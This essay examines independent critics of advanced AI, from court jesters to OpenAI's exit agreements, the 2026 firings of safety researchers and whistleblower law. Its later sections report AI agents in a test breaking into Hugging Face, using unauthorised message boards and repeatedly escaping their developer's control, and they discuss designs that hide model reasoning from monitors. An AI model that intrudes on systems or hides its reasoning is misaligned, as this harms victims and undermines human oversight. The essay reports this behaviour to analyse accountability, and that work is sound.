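# Independent critics of advanced AI: who could play the jester's role, and what protects them from capture

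## The court jester and what an independent critic needs

An independent critic of advanced AI is a person or body that can publish unwelcome findings about the companies and governments that build or deploy it, without their consent. Candidates include employees, journalists, academic researchers, campaign groups, government testers and outside evaluators, which test a company's AI models or examine its safety practices. Most depend in some way on the people they judge, whether for a salary, a grant, access to a model or an interview. Royal courts had a similar problem, and the court jester was one partial solution. A jester was an entertainer whom a ruler kept in the household and allowed to mock powerful people, sometimes on matters of state, but the ruler also paid him and could dismiss him.

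Archibald Armstrong held the post in England for more than thirty years. According to tradition, he began as a sheep thief in the Scottish borders. He entered the service of James VI of Scotland, moved south when James also became king of England, and from 1611 drew a pension of two shillings a day. Charles I kept him on and gave him a thousand acres in Ireland. His favourite target in later years was William Laud, the Archbishop of Canterbury, a short man who resented remarks about his height. Armstrong once said grace in front of him with the words "Great praise be given to God and little laud to the devil".

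Armstrong lost his post over a joke about Scotland. In 1637 Charles and Laud imposed a new prayer book on the Scottish church, and the Scots rebelled. On 11 March 1638 Armstrong met Laud on his way to the council chamber and asked him who was the fool now and whether he had heard the news from Stirling about the liturgy. Rushworth's *Historical Collections*, a compilation of state papers from the period, prints the order that the council made the same day, dated 1637 because the English year then began on 25 March. Armstrong was to have his coat pulled over his head, lose his post and leave the court for "certain scandalous words of a high nature", which two witnesses confirmed. Officials carried out the order at once. Laud was among those who judged Armstrong for insulting him, and his name comes second, after the King's, in the list of those present.

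Armstrong's case shows four features of the jester's role. He was close to power, and could confront an archbishop in a palace corridor with that week's news. He had a licence to speak, which had protected him through decades of insults. He had no power to decide anything, so the prayer book stayed in force whatever he said about it. And he depended on his patron for his pension, lodging and clothes. Because of this dependence, a single order took away his access, licence and income together. He had a point, since the quarrel over the prayer book led to a war with the Scots that Charles lost, but that didn't help him. Armstrong took his revenge in a pamphlet called *Archy's Dream*, but he published it in 1641, when Parliament had already arrested Laud and the archbishop could no longer hurt him.

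For comparison, Rushworth's account of the same weeks also covers John Lilburne, who attacked the bishops with no licence at all. A decree of July 1637 forbade anyone to print a book unless the Archbishop of Canterbury, the Bishop of London or a university chancellor had approved it. The decree gave editorial control, the power to approve, change or block what a critic publishes, to some of the people critics most wanted to criticise. In February 1638 the Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges, tried Lilburne for printing and distributing unlicensed pamphlets. He refused to take the court's oath. The judges fined him £500 and had him whipped through the streets from the Fleet prison to Westminster, about a mile. When he threw more pamphlets to the crowd from the pillory, they had him gagged, and he stamped his feet. He stayed in prison until November 1640, when a new Parliament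 met and released him. The House of Lords later annulled the sentence as illegal.

Armstrong lost only his job for mocking the same churchmen whose other critics went to the pillory, so his jester's licence protected him a good deal. But the King and his council decided how far that protection went, and they could change their minds in a morning. Lilburne had no such protection until Parliament, a rival power, had its own reasons to provide it.

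### How much the jester's licence covered

Beatrice Otto's *Fools Are Everywhere* (2001) collects evidence of jesters from China, India, Persia, Africa and Europe, and treats the right to speak freely as a central part of the job. Chinese court entertainers known as *you* could speak without giving offence as long as they used jokes, songs or dance and did not remonstrate in earnest. A common technique was to agree with the ruler's bad idea and push it further. When King Zhuang of Chu wanted to bury a favourite horse with the honours due to a high official, the entertainer You Meng proposed a still grander funeral, and the king dropped the plan.

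Otto gives several reasons why rulers tolerated this. Jesters had low rank and rarely wanted more, so a king had little reason to suspect that their advice was self-serving. A joke let the king change course without losing face. The jester was also, in her words, "no rebel or revolutionary". He took the victim's side against a particular excess without challenging the king's rule.

It is harder to say how often the jesters' frankness worked. Otto reports that in the Chinese records, rulers heeded jesters far more often than they ignored or punished them. That count probably overstates the jesters' success, because chroniclers had more reason to record a ruler relenting than ignoring a jester, and nothing to record when a jester kept quiet. Otto also quotes a sceptic who calls the truth-telling jester a common myth that Erasmus and Shakespeare did much to shape. The sceptic says respected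 official jesters existed only in a few places and periods, such as England around 1600. Otto replies that the examples come from too many courts and centuries for that. She seems right that jesters had licence to speak frankly, since it appears independently in places Shakespeare didn't influence, but her examples are weaker evidence that this licence regularly changed policy.

Part of the trouble is that stories about jesters get embellished over time. The Garden of Forking Paths' *Why We Need Fools*, an essay on jesters and modern rulers, retells how the jester George Buchanan tricked James VI into signing away his throne for fifteen days, to teach him to read documents before signing them. The historical Buchanan was the king's tutor and a distinguished scholar, and later popular booklets turned him into a jester. The story of Armstrong's dismissal was embellished too. The Gentleman's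 Magazine's 1821 retelling, *Archibald Armstrong, Jester*, says the King also had him flogged, but the council's order does not include flogging.

The remaining evidence is less flattering to the institution but more useful. *Uncouth language to a Princes ears* (2011), a historical study of Armstrong's career, finds that the jest against Laud was in character for him and describes the "fluid boundaries of acceptable criticism" at the Stuart court. No written rule defined what a jester could say, so Armstrong found the limit by crossing it, and the people he had offended decided afterwards where it had been.

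### The jester who managed the money

Tonga revived the office in 1999, with an appointment that shows a different weakness. The kingdom had earned about $30 million by selling passports, mostly to people who wanted a way out of Hong Kong before its return to China, and had left $20 million of it with Bank of America. Jesse Bogdonoff, an employee of the bank, persuaded King Taufa'ahau Tupou IV to let him invest it. According to The Garden of Forking Paths, the fund earned $11.8 million over the next five years. Bogdonoff then decided to leave the bank. Regulations would have barred him from handling the account on his own, but he could keep managing the money if the kingdom employed him directly. He pointed out that he was born on April Fools' Day and proposed himself as court jester, and the king agreed.

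Most of the fund then went into a Nevada company that dealt in viaticals, which are life insurance policies bought from terminally ill people. The company promised a fixed return of 30 per cent a year but went bankrupt. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that a smaller sum had gone into Trinity Flywheel Power, which Bogdonoff owned. Tonga accused him of investing unwisely and taking inflated commissions. According to *Tonga court jester ‘to pay $1m’* (2004), he agreed to pay $1 million in a settlement that required neither side to admit liability.

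Like Armstrong, Bogdonoff was close to the king and held the jester's title by royal decree. But he was also the king's financial adviser, and somebody ought to have warned the king about the large risks Bogdonoff was taking. He therefore had a conflict of interest on the matter where the king most needed candid advice. A licence to speak removes the penalty for saying unwelcome things, but not the critic's own reasons for keeping quiet. The title can also mislead, since in this case it was used to solve an employment problem.

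### Moving in good society without belonging to it

The Polish philosopher Leszek Kołakowski proposed a jester with fewer ties. His essay "The Priest and the Jester" (1959) contrasts two attitudes that he found in every period of intellectual life. The priest guards an absolute truth handed down by tradition. The jester moves in good society without belonging to it, and doubts whatever that society takes for granted. Adam Michnik (2000), a leading Polish dissident of the next generation, argued that the jester has to come from outside the elite and watch it from the sidelines to notice that its certainties are open to question, but that he also has to move in its circles to get close enough to the leader to be impertinent to him.

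*None of It Matters Now* (Edison, 2025) reads Kołakowski's priest as an emblem of communist dogmatism and his essay as an attack on authoritarian state socialism by a man who still called himself a Marxist. Kołakowski was also still a party member. According to *Jester and Priest*, The Nation's essay on his life, he and his friends had lost faith in the ideology by 1956 but stayed in the party because it offered the only arena for legal political activity. In 1966 he told a student meeting that they had nothing to celebrate on the anniversary of Poland's break with Stalinism, and the party expelled him. In 1968 he lost his chair at Warsaw University for defending student protesters. He left the country and taught at McGill, Berkeley and Oxford.

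Kołakowski's definition treats the jester as a habit of mind and leaves out who pays the critic. For years, his own income came from a state university under the party he was mocking. He could keep writing after 1968 because universities abroad would employ him and the Polish authorities had no say in it. Armstrong, by contrast, had no other court to go to. An independent critic therefore needs a living that the target cannot take away, which neither the old jester's role nor Kołakowski's version guarantees.

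Kołakowski also came to think that he had undervalued the priest. Edison writes that by the time Kołakowski left Poland, he saw priest and jester as equally crucial dimensions of human life. That revision is sensible for anyone who wants to use criticism to govern, because a critic can expose a bad practice, but someone else has to set the standard it violates and hold people to it.

### Whether permitted criticism helps the powerful

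Rulers may allow mockery because it does them good. The anthropologist Max Gluckman, in *Rituals of Rebellion in South-East Africa* (1954), described ceremonies in which Swazi subjects sang of their hatred for the king, and Zulu women put on men's clothes and herded the cattle normally forbidden to them. He argued that acting out resentment strengthened the social order, because people attacked the king while taking kingship itself for granted. The literary critic Terry Eagleton, in *Walter Benjamin, or Towards a Revolutionary Criticism* (1981), made a similar point about European carnival, which he called "a contained popular blow-off", and quoted Shakespeare's line that there is no slander in an allowed fool.

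Otto's account of the jester as loyal to the throne fits this rather well. The equivalent in the AI industry would be a critic whom a company invites in and whose presence reassures customers and ministers, but who doesn't change what the company releases. Psychology experiments comparing appointed dissenters with sincere ones raise a related doubt.

The main reply is that rulers have treated mockery as dangerous. James C. Scott, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), observed that church and state authorities spent centuries trying to suppress or tame carnival. They would have had little reason to do so if carnival kept their subjects quiet. Charles's council did not regard Armstrong as a safety valve either. Gluckman himself limited his claim to societies in which nobody seriously questioned the established order, and Scotland in 1638 was not such a society.

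The objection also confuses two audiences. Criticism may help a discontented public let off steam, but a jester's remark to a king, or an evaluator's report to a board of directors, reaches the people who make the decision and can change it even if no one else hears of it. By contrast, a satire that amuses millions may change nothing. The claim that "permitted criticism props up power" is therefore too general to be true or false. Whether it holds for a given critic depends partly on whether the target could have stopped publication and whether the target acted differently afterwards.

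### How critics come to serve the people they judge

Capture is the process by which a critic or regulator comes to serve the interests of those it should judge. The term comes from the study of government agencies. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. The state can keep out new competitors, grant subsidies or fix prices, which no firm can do for itself. A small industry gains a great deal from these favours, so it organises and offers politicians votes and money. The cost to each member of the public is slight, and the public mostly does not notice. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks and where railways carried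 freight over long distances, and so had less to fear from competition by road.

In "Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis" (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak argued that regulators can come to share an industry's view of the world without bribes or job offers. They lean towards the opinions of people they see as their own kind, people they regard as cleverer or more successful than themselves, and people they meet socially. Kwak called this cultural capture. He thought that Stigler's account, in which everybody knows what they want and bargains for it, missed much of what went wrong in American financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. Cultural capture is harder to detect than bargaining because the regulator is sincere, and harder to prove because a regulator who agrees with an industry may have listened to a good argument.

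Five routes to capture are common among critics of all kinds, including regulators. The most familiar is money. A laboratory that tests a product for its manufacturer and wants repeat business has a reason to play down failures, and experiments on auditors have measured how much such payment biases the results. Access also influences critics who take no money. A technology reporter who receives new devices a week before their release knows that a harsh review may end that early access. Kołakowski and his friends kept their party membership for a similar reason.

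Career prospects can influence an official even if nobody in the industry has mentioned a job, because someone who expects to apply for one within a few years will hesitate to make enemies there. Shared outlook is what Kwak calls cultural capture. For example, a bank examiner who trained alongside the bankers may find their account of a risky loan natural. Threat is the bluntest pressure, and it also works on people who are never punished. The Star Chamber judges wrote into Lilburne's sentence that they were punishing him so that "others may be the more deterred". A printer who read of it might then turn down the next pamphlet.

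These routes call for different protections. Outside funding reduces financial dependence but doesn't address a shared outlook, and a law against retaliation doesn't help a critic who mainly wants to keep being invited.

An early picture of how this looks in AI comes from Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about industry influence in the United States. The outcomes that most worried the experts were an absence of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favours some goals at the expense of others. Asked how companies exert influence, they named these channels most often:

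| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influence over university research | 10 |
| Information management: control over what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Seventeen interviews is a small sample, and the counts show what informed people believed was happening, not whether any official or researcher changed a position as a result. An expert who did not mention a channel may have been thinking of another. Still, agenda-setting comes first, ahead of lobbying, and it does not require anyone to be corrupt. The list also includes universities and the press, which people usually rely on to watch everyone else. Threats are not among the six channels.

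Information management is especially powerful in AI because the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold most of the evidence about those models. Their staff know what went into the training data, run the internal tests, see the failures, and work with new models for weeks or months before anyone else can. An outsider usually gets the finished product, through much the same interface as a paying customer, and whatever documents the developer publishes. If the developer leaves out a test that went badly, the outsider has no obvious way to find out that it took place.

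A developer's account of its models therefore needs checking by someone who does not answer to the developer but can see much of what its employees see. These two requirements are hard to meet together. Employees have the access, but the company pays them, often partly in shares, and can dismiss them as quickly as Charles dismissed Armstrong.

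## Employees who criticised OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, pays its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take vested equity away from people who left and then criticised the company. Armstrong lost his future pension when he was dismissed, whereas people leaving OpenAI risked losing pay they had already earned.

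### The exit papers

Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, obtained the papers and explained them in two articles that month. When someone resigned, OpenAI sent them a separation agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. A confidentiality clause barred anyone who signed from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, and the company could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales in which staff turned equity into cash. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the offer expired after seven days, and the company resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer.

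Employers often pay extra severance for a non-disparagement promise, but OpenAI offered people what they already owned. The secrecy clause also misled outsiders, because a journalist who noticed that former staff rarely complained could not tell whether they were content or had signed a promise not to criticise the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement, which left him free to tell people that it existed. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). He also said that he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali,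 Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts that equity at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo said it made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Her second article described company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel equity. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel vested equity whether or not they had signed, and released them from the non-disparagement clause unless it bound both sides.

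Publicity took about a week to undo a contract that had kept people quiet for years. This required someone willing to lose most of his savings and a reporter who could obtain the documents. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, say the law gave Kokotajlo little protection.

In July 2024 other whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI had illegally restricted its staff through severance and nondisclosure agreements. According to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024), Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, took up the complaint in a letter to the company. He also cited a report that OpenAI had rushed safety testing of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May launch date, over employees' objections. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded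 that the launch was stressful for its teams.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo was one of them. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), about half of the signers withheld their names, and three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

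1. To make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns about risk with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise such concerns publicly or with those same bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
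4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signers conceded a lot to the companies. The third request lets companies protect their trade secrets, and the letter accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. The fourth request is harder for a company to accept because the employee decides when the other processes have failed. The signers wanted it because ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

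A promise not to retaliate is useful only if people can check whether it was kept. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on AI safety and said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied, and that her objections played no part in the firing. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. Outsiders also cannot rule out that OpenAI fired her for the reason it gave.

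### The dismissals of October 2026

The same difficulty arose on a larger scale when OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety and had argued for keeping a model's reasoning visible to people. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another program can read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, which Wang co-wrote, urging companies to keep those steps readable.

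The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

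Korbak had a different reason to talk to Greenblatt. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examine the incident. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which had contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs. They messaged each other on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted app. Within the company, Korbak argued that METR might not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

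On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

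OpenAI first said that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders added that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They said the decisions were not about raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising them.

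The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and, in part, from one another's. In a post of 8 October, reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said a manager told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it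 at once.

### What the evidence supports

Neither side disputes that disappearing messages were sent to Greenblatt. Because the messages are gone, neither side can show what they contained or whether they were harmless. Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. All three researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information. OpenAI later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but gave no details.

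The fact that all three were safety advocates does not establish OpenAI's motive. The leak concerned the design question on which they had campaigned, and two of them had been in touch with the suspected leaker, so both an honest inquiry and a search for a pretext would have reached them early. OpenAI had itself put Korbak on the METR work, and its research leaders agreed in public that companies should preserve monitorability, both of which count in its favour. However, it gave no written reasons, which counts against it. Its treatment of Wang is also hard to understand, since the spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the email access itself.

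Balesni has since written that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation, with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer. If that is what happened, these three did not leak anything and there was no plan to silence them. The investigation's findings would help show whether this explanation is right, as would evidence of how OpenAI treats employees who use Signal to talk to outsiders about other subjects.

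Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The letter also cites a New York Times report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is right, these two employees raised an accurate warning internally, as companies prefer, and it did not prevent the break-in.

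One of Korbak's fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The company has not done so outright. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside evaluators, although former OpenAI safety researchers find the terms unacceptable, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Korbak also says that his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations or to raise safety concerns. He is an interested party, and nobody has surveyed OpenAI's staff. But the fear is plausible whatever the company's motive was, because an employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over contact with an evaluator, and who doesn't know which message was the problem, has good reason to contact evaluators less.

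### What whistleblower law covers

American employers can generally dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. Retaliating against a whistleblower is illegal only if the law covers that kind of person, the kind of problem they reported and the recipient they reported it to. Three sets of rules matter most for AI companies.

| Rules | People they protect | What those people may report | To whom |
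|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| The EU whistleblower directive, which covers the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders, among others | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely ones | The employer's reporting channel, or national and EU authorities; the public under certain conditions |
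| The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security lapses that could let foreigners steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a specific danger | Federal agencies, Congress, or superiors |

SB 53 is the only one of the three written for AI companies and already in force. It applies to developers of the largest models. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report internally.

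The Act is narrowest in which employees it protects. It may not cover contractors, or an engineer who discovers a dangerous flaw while working on something else. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this to late amendments that reduced the number of people eligible. An older California law protects employees more generally, but only if they suspect a breach of the law.

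The EU's whistleblower directive protects far more kinds of people, and lets them go public if they have reasonable grounds to think that the danger is imminent, or if the authorities fail to act in time. It also makes the employer prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. But each member state applies the directive through its own law, so an OpenAI employee in Dublin can rely on it much more easily than one in San Francisco. A whistleblower's report must also concern a breach of the law, but a developer that neglects a serious danger may be committing one, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

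The American bill would go furthest in covering dangers that break no law, since it treats a failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger as a violation. Senator Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In late September 2026, days before the dismissals, he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill was still pending on 5 November.

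### How the dismissed researchers would fare

If Korbak is right that OpenAI fired him for warning about models whose thinking people cannot monitor, he may have a claim under SB 53. He raised the warnings inside the company, and his work on the Hugging Face incident probably makes him the kind of employee the law protects. It would cover a warning to a superior if he had reasonable cause to believe there was a catastrophic risk. He would need to show that the warning contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway. Balesni could make a similar case based on his talks with a senior executive.

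If OpenAI fired Korbak for communicating with METR, the reason he says a manager gave him, SB 53 would protect him much less, even if all his messages were about safety. METR is a private nonprofit, not an Attorney General or a federal authority, and it has no authority over OpenAI's staff. The American bill would not cover such messages either. The European directive does not count a private message to an evaluator as public disclosure, but it does allow an outside organisation to run a company's reporting channel. A developer could therefore appoint an evaluator to run its channel, and staff who reported a breach to the evaluator would have legal protection.

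Whistleblower law may not fit Korbak's case well. It usually covers people who tell outsiders what their employer wanted to hide, but Korbak says OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR. He has asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also help the company, because it could then point to the rule an employee had broken.

The subject of the warning also weakens the employee's legal claim. No law requires a developer to build models whose reasoning people can read. A design that makes future misbehaviour harder to catch is a real worry, but an employee who objects at the planning stage can't name an incident, a date or a victim, so a court might not find the danger "specific and substantial". That employee has a weaker claim than someone who waits for the first accident, even though the design is easiest to change during planning.

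### The case for secrecy

The companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A new model design can cost a great deal to develop and may decide who leads the market, and a competitor needs only a short description to start copying it. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, has promised METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees, but it told its employees not to share model architectures because the risk of leaks was high. Espionage is another reason for secrecy. A few weeks before the dismissals, according to The Free Press Journal, police arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. A company that fears spies has reason to distrust self-deleting messages, whoever receives them.

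A company planning to sell shares to the public has another reason for caution. American securities law limits what it may say before the offering, and a stray disclosure about an important product can mislead investors and lead to lawsuits. OpenAI did not give this reason in its statement of 9 October. Nor does the reason extend to reports of possible violations to the SEC, whose rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to prevent them.

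Since 2016, federal trade secrets law has made a similar exception for people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. The exception does not cover disclosures to an evaluator, or reports of a danger that is legal. Extending it to evaluators would carry some risk for the companies, since a private nonprofit may be easier to infiltrate than a government agency, and its staff may later work for a competitor. But companies already accept that risk when they invite evaluators in, and they manage it with contracts and a right to remove confidential passages from reports.

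Critics of the dismissals reply that such secrecy leaves the companies to judge themselves. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that, for now, AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, found the intruders and told OpenAI about them, but it holds for incidents with no outside victim. In November, California sued over the attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are accurate, a state with subpoena powers could not get from the company information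 that some of its employees presumably had.

A company can often protect its designs and still let staff talk about danger. An employee can report that a test environment leaks, or that nobody is reading the monitoring logs, without describing how a model works. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before he shared anything. But his subject made this unusually difficult, because the design that OpenAI most wanted to protect was, in his view, also the hazard. An evaluator who cannot learn how a model reasons will struggle to judge whether people can still monitor it. Anthropic's rule against sharing model architectures would have stopped him too.

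## The METR and Redwood investigation inside OpenAI

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model operating under reduced safeguards. At the end of the month, the company let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research into its offices to study what the agents had done. Greenblatt's messages with OpenAI staff later figured in the October dismissals.

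Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had no legal right of access to OpenAI. They saw what OpenAI agreed to show them, and OpenAI could delete confidential material from what they wrote, but it did not pay them. Their work therefore tests what happens to a critic who depends on a company for access but hardly at all for money. They published their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI published its own.

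### How two days became six

The agreement of 29 July gave the investigators two days on the premises. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote out. They also received part of an improvised message board that the agents had used to communicate. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board, which had 1.2 million entries. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data were and had little time to examine the larger sets.

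OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. Before that visit, they proposed a much broader set of data but offered to continue with what they had if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying the broader set would take a long time to assemble. To measure the gap, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. At first they could find the agents for only three of the 15. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

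OpenAI then used a simple search, like one the investigators had outlined, to collect a fuller set of about 1,200 transcripts, and invited them back again for 15 and 16 August. The investigators already had some of these transcripts. This time Wijk and colleagues could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them.

A report written after the planned two days would have rested on less than a third of the evidence. The investigators couldn't force OpenAI to hand over the rest, but they could tell readers it was missing. OpenAI would then have had to publish its own account next to an outside report with that warning. This was probably the investigators' best leverage, though it would be weaker against a company that cared less about its reputation. OpenAI also deserves some credit for running the check that confirmed how little it had handed over.

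### What OpenAI kept out of the investigation

OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, what reasoning they gave, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

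All other questions were out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own inquiry, its planned remedies and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigation also did not cover two events that OpenAI staff had reported at Black Hat, a security conference held in August: agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

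The seven questions therefore dealt almost entirely with the agents' conduct, not the company's. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The outside investigators had no mandate to explain this delay, although the public had good reason to want an independent explanation.

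METR had described a more thorough investigation in July. In The Decoder's summary, independent researchers would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A full inquiry might take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the investigators eventually got nearly complete transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, but they could not run the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

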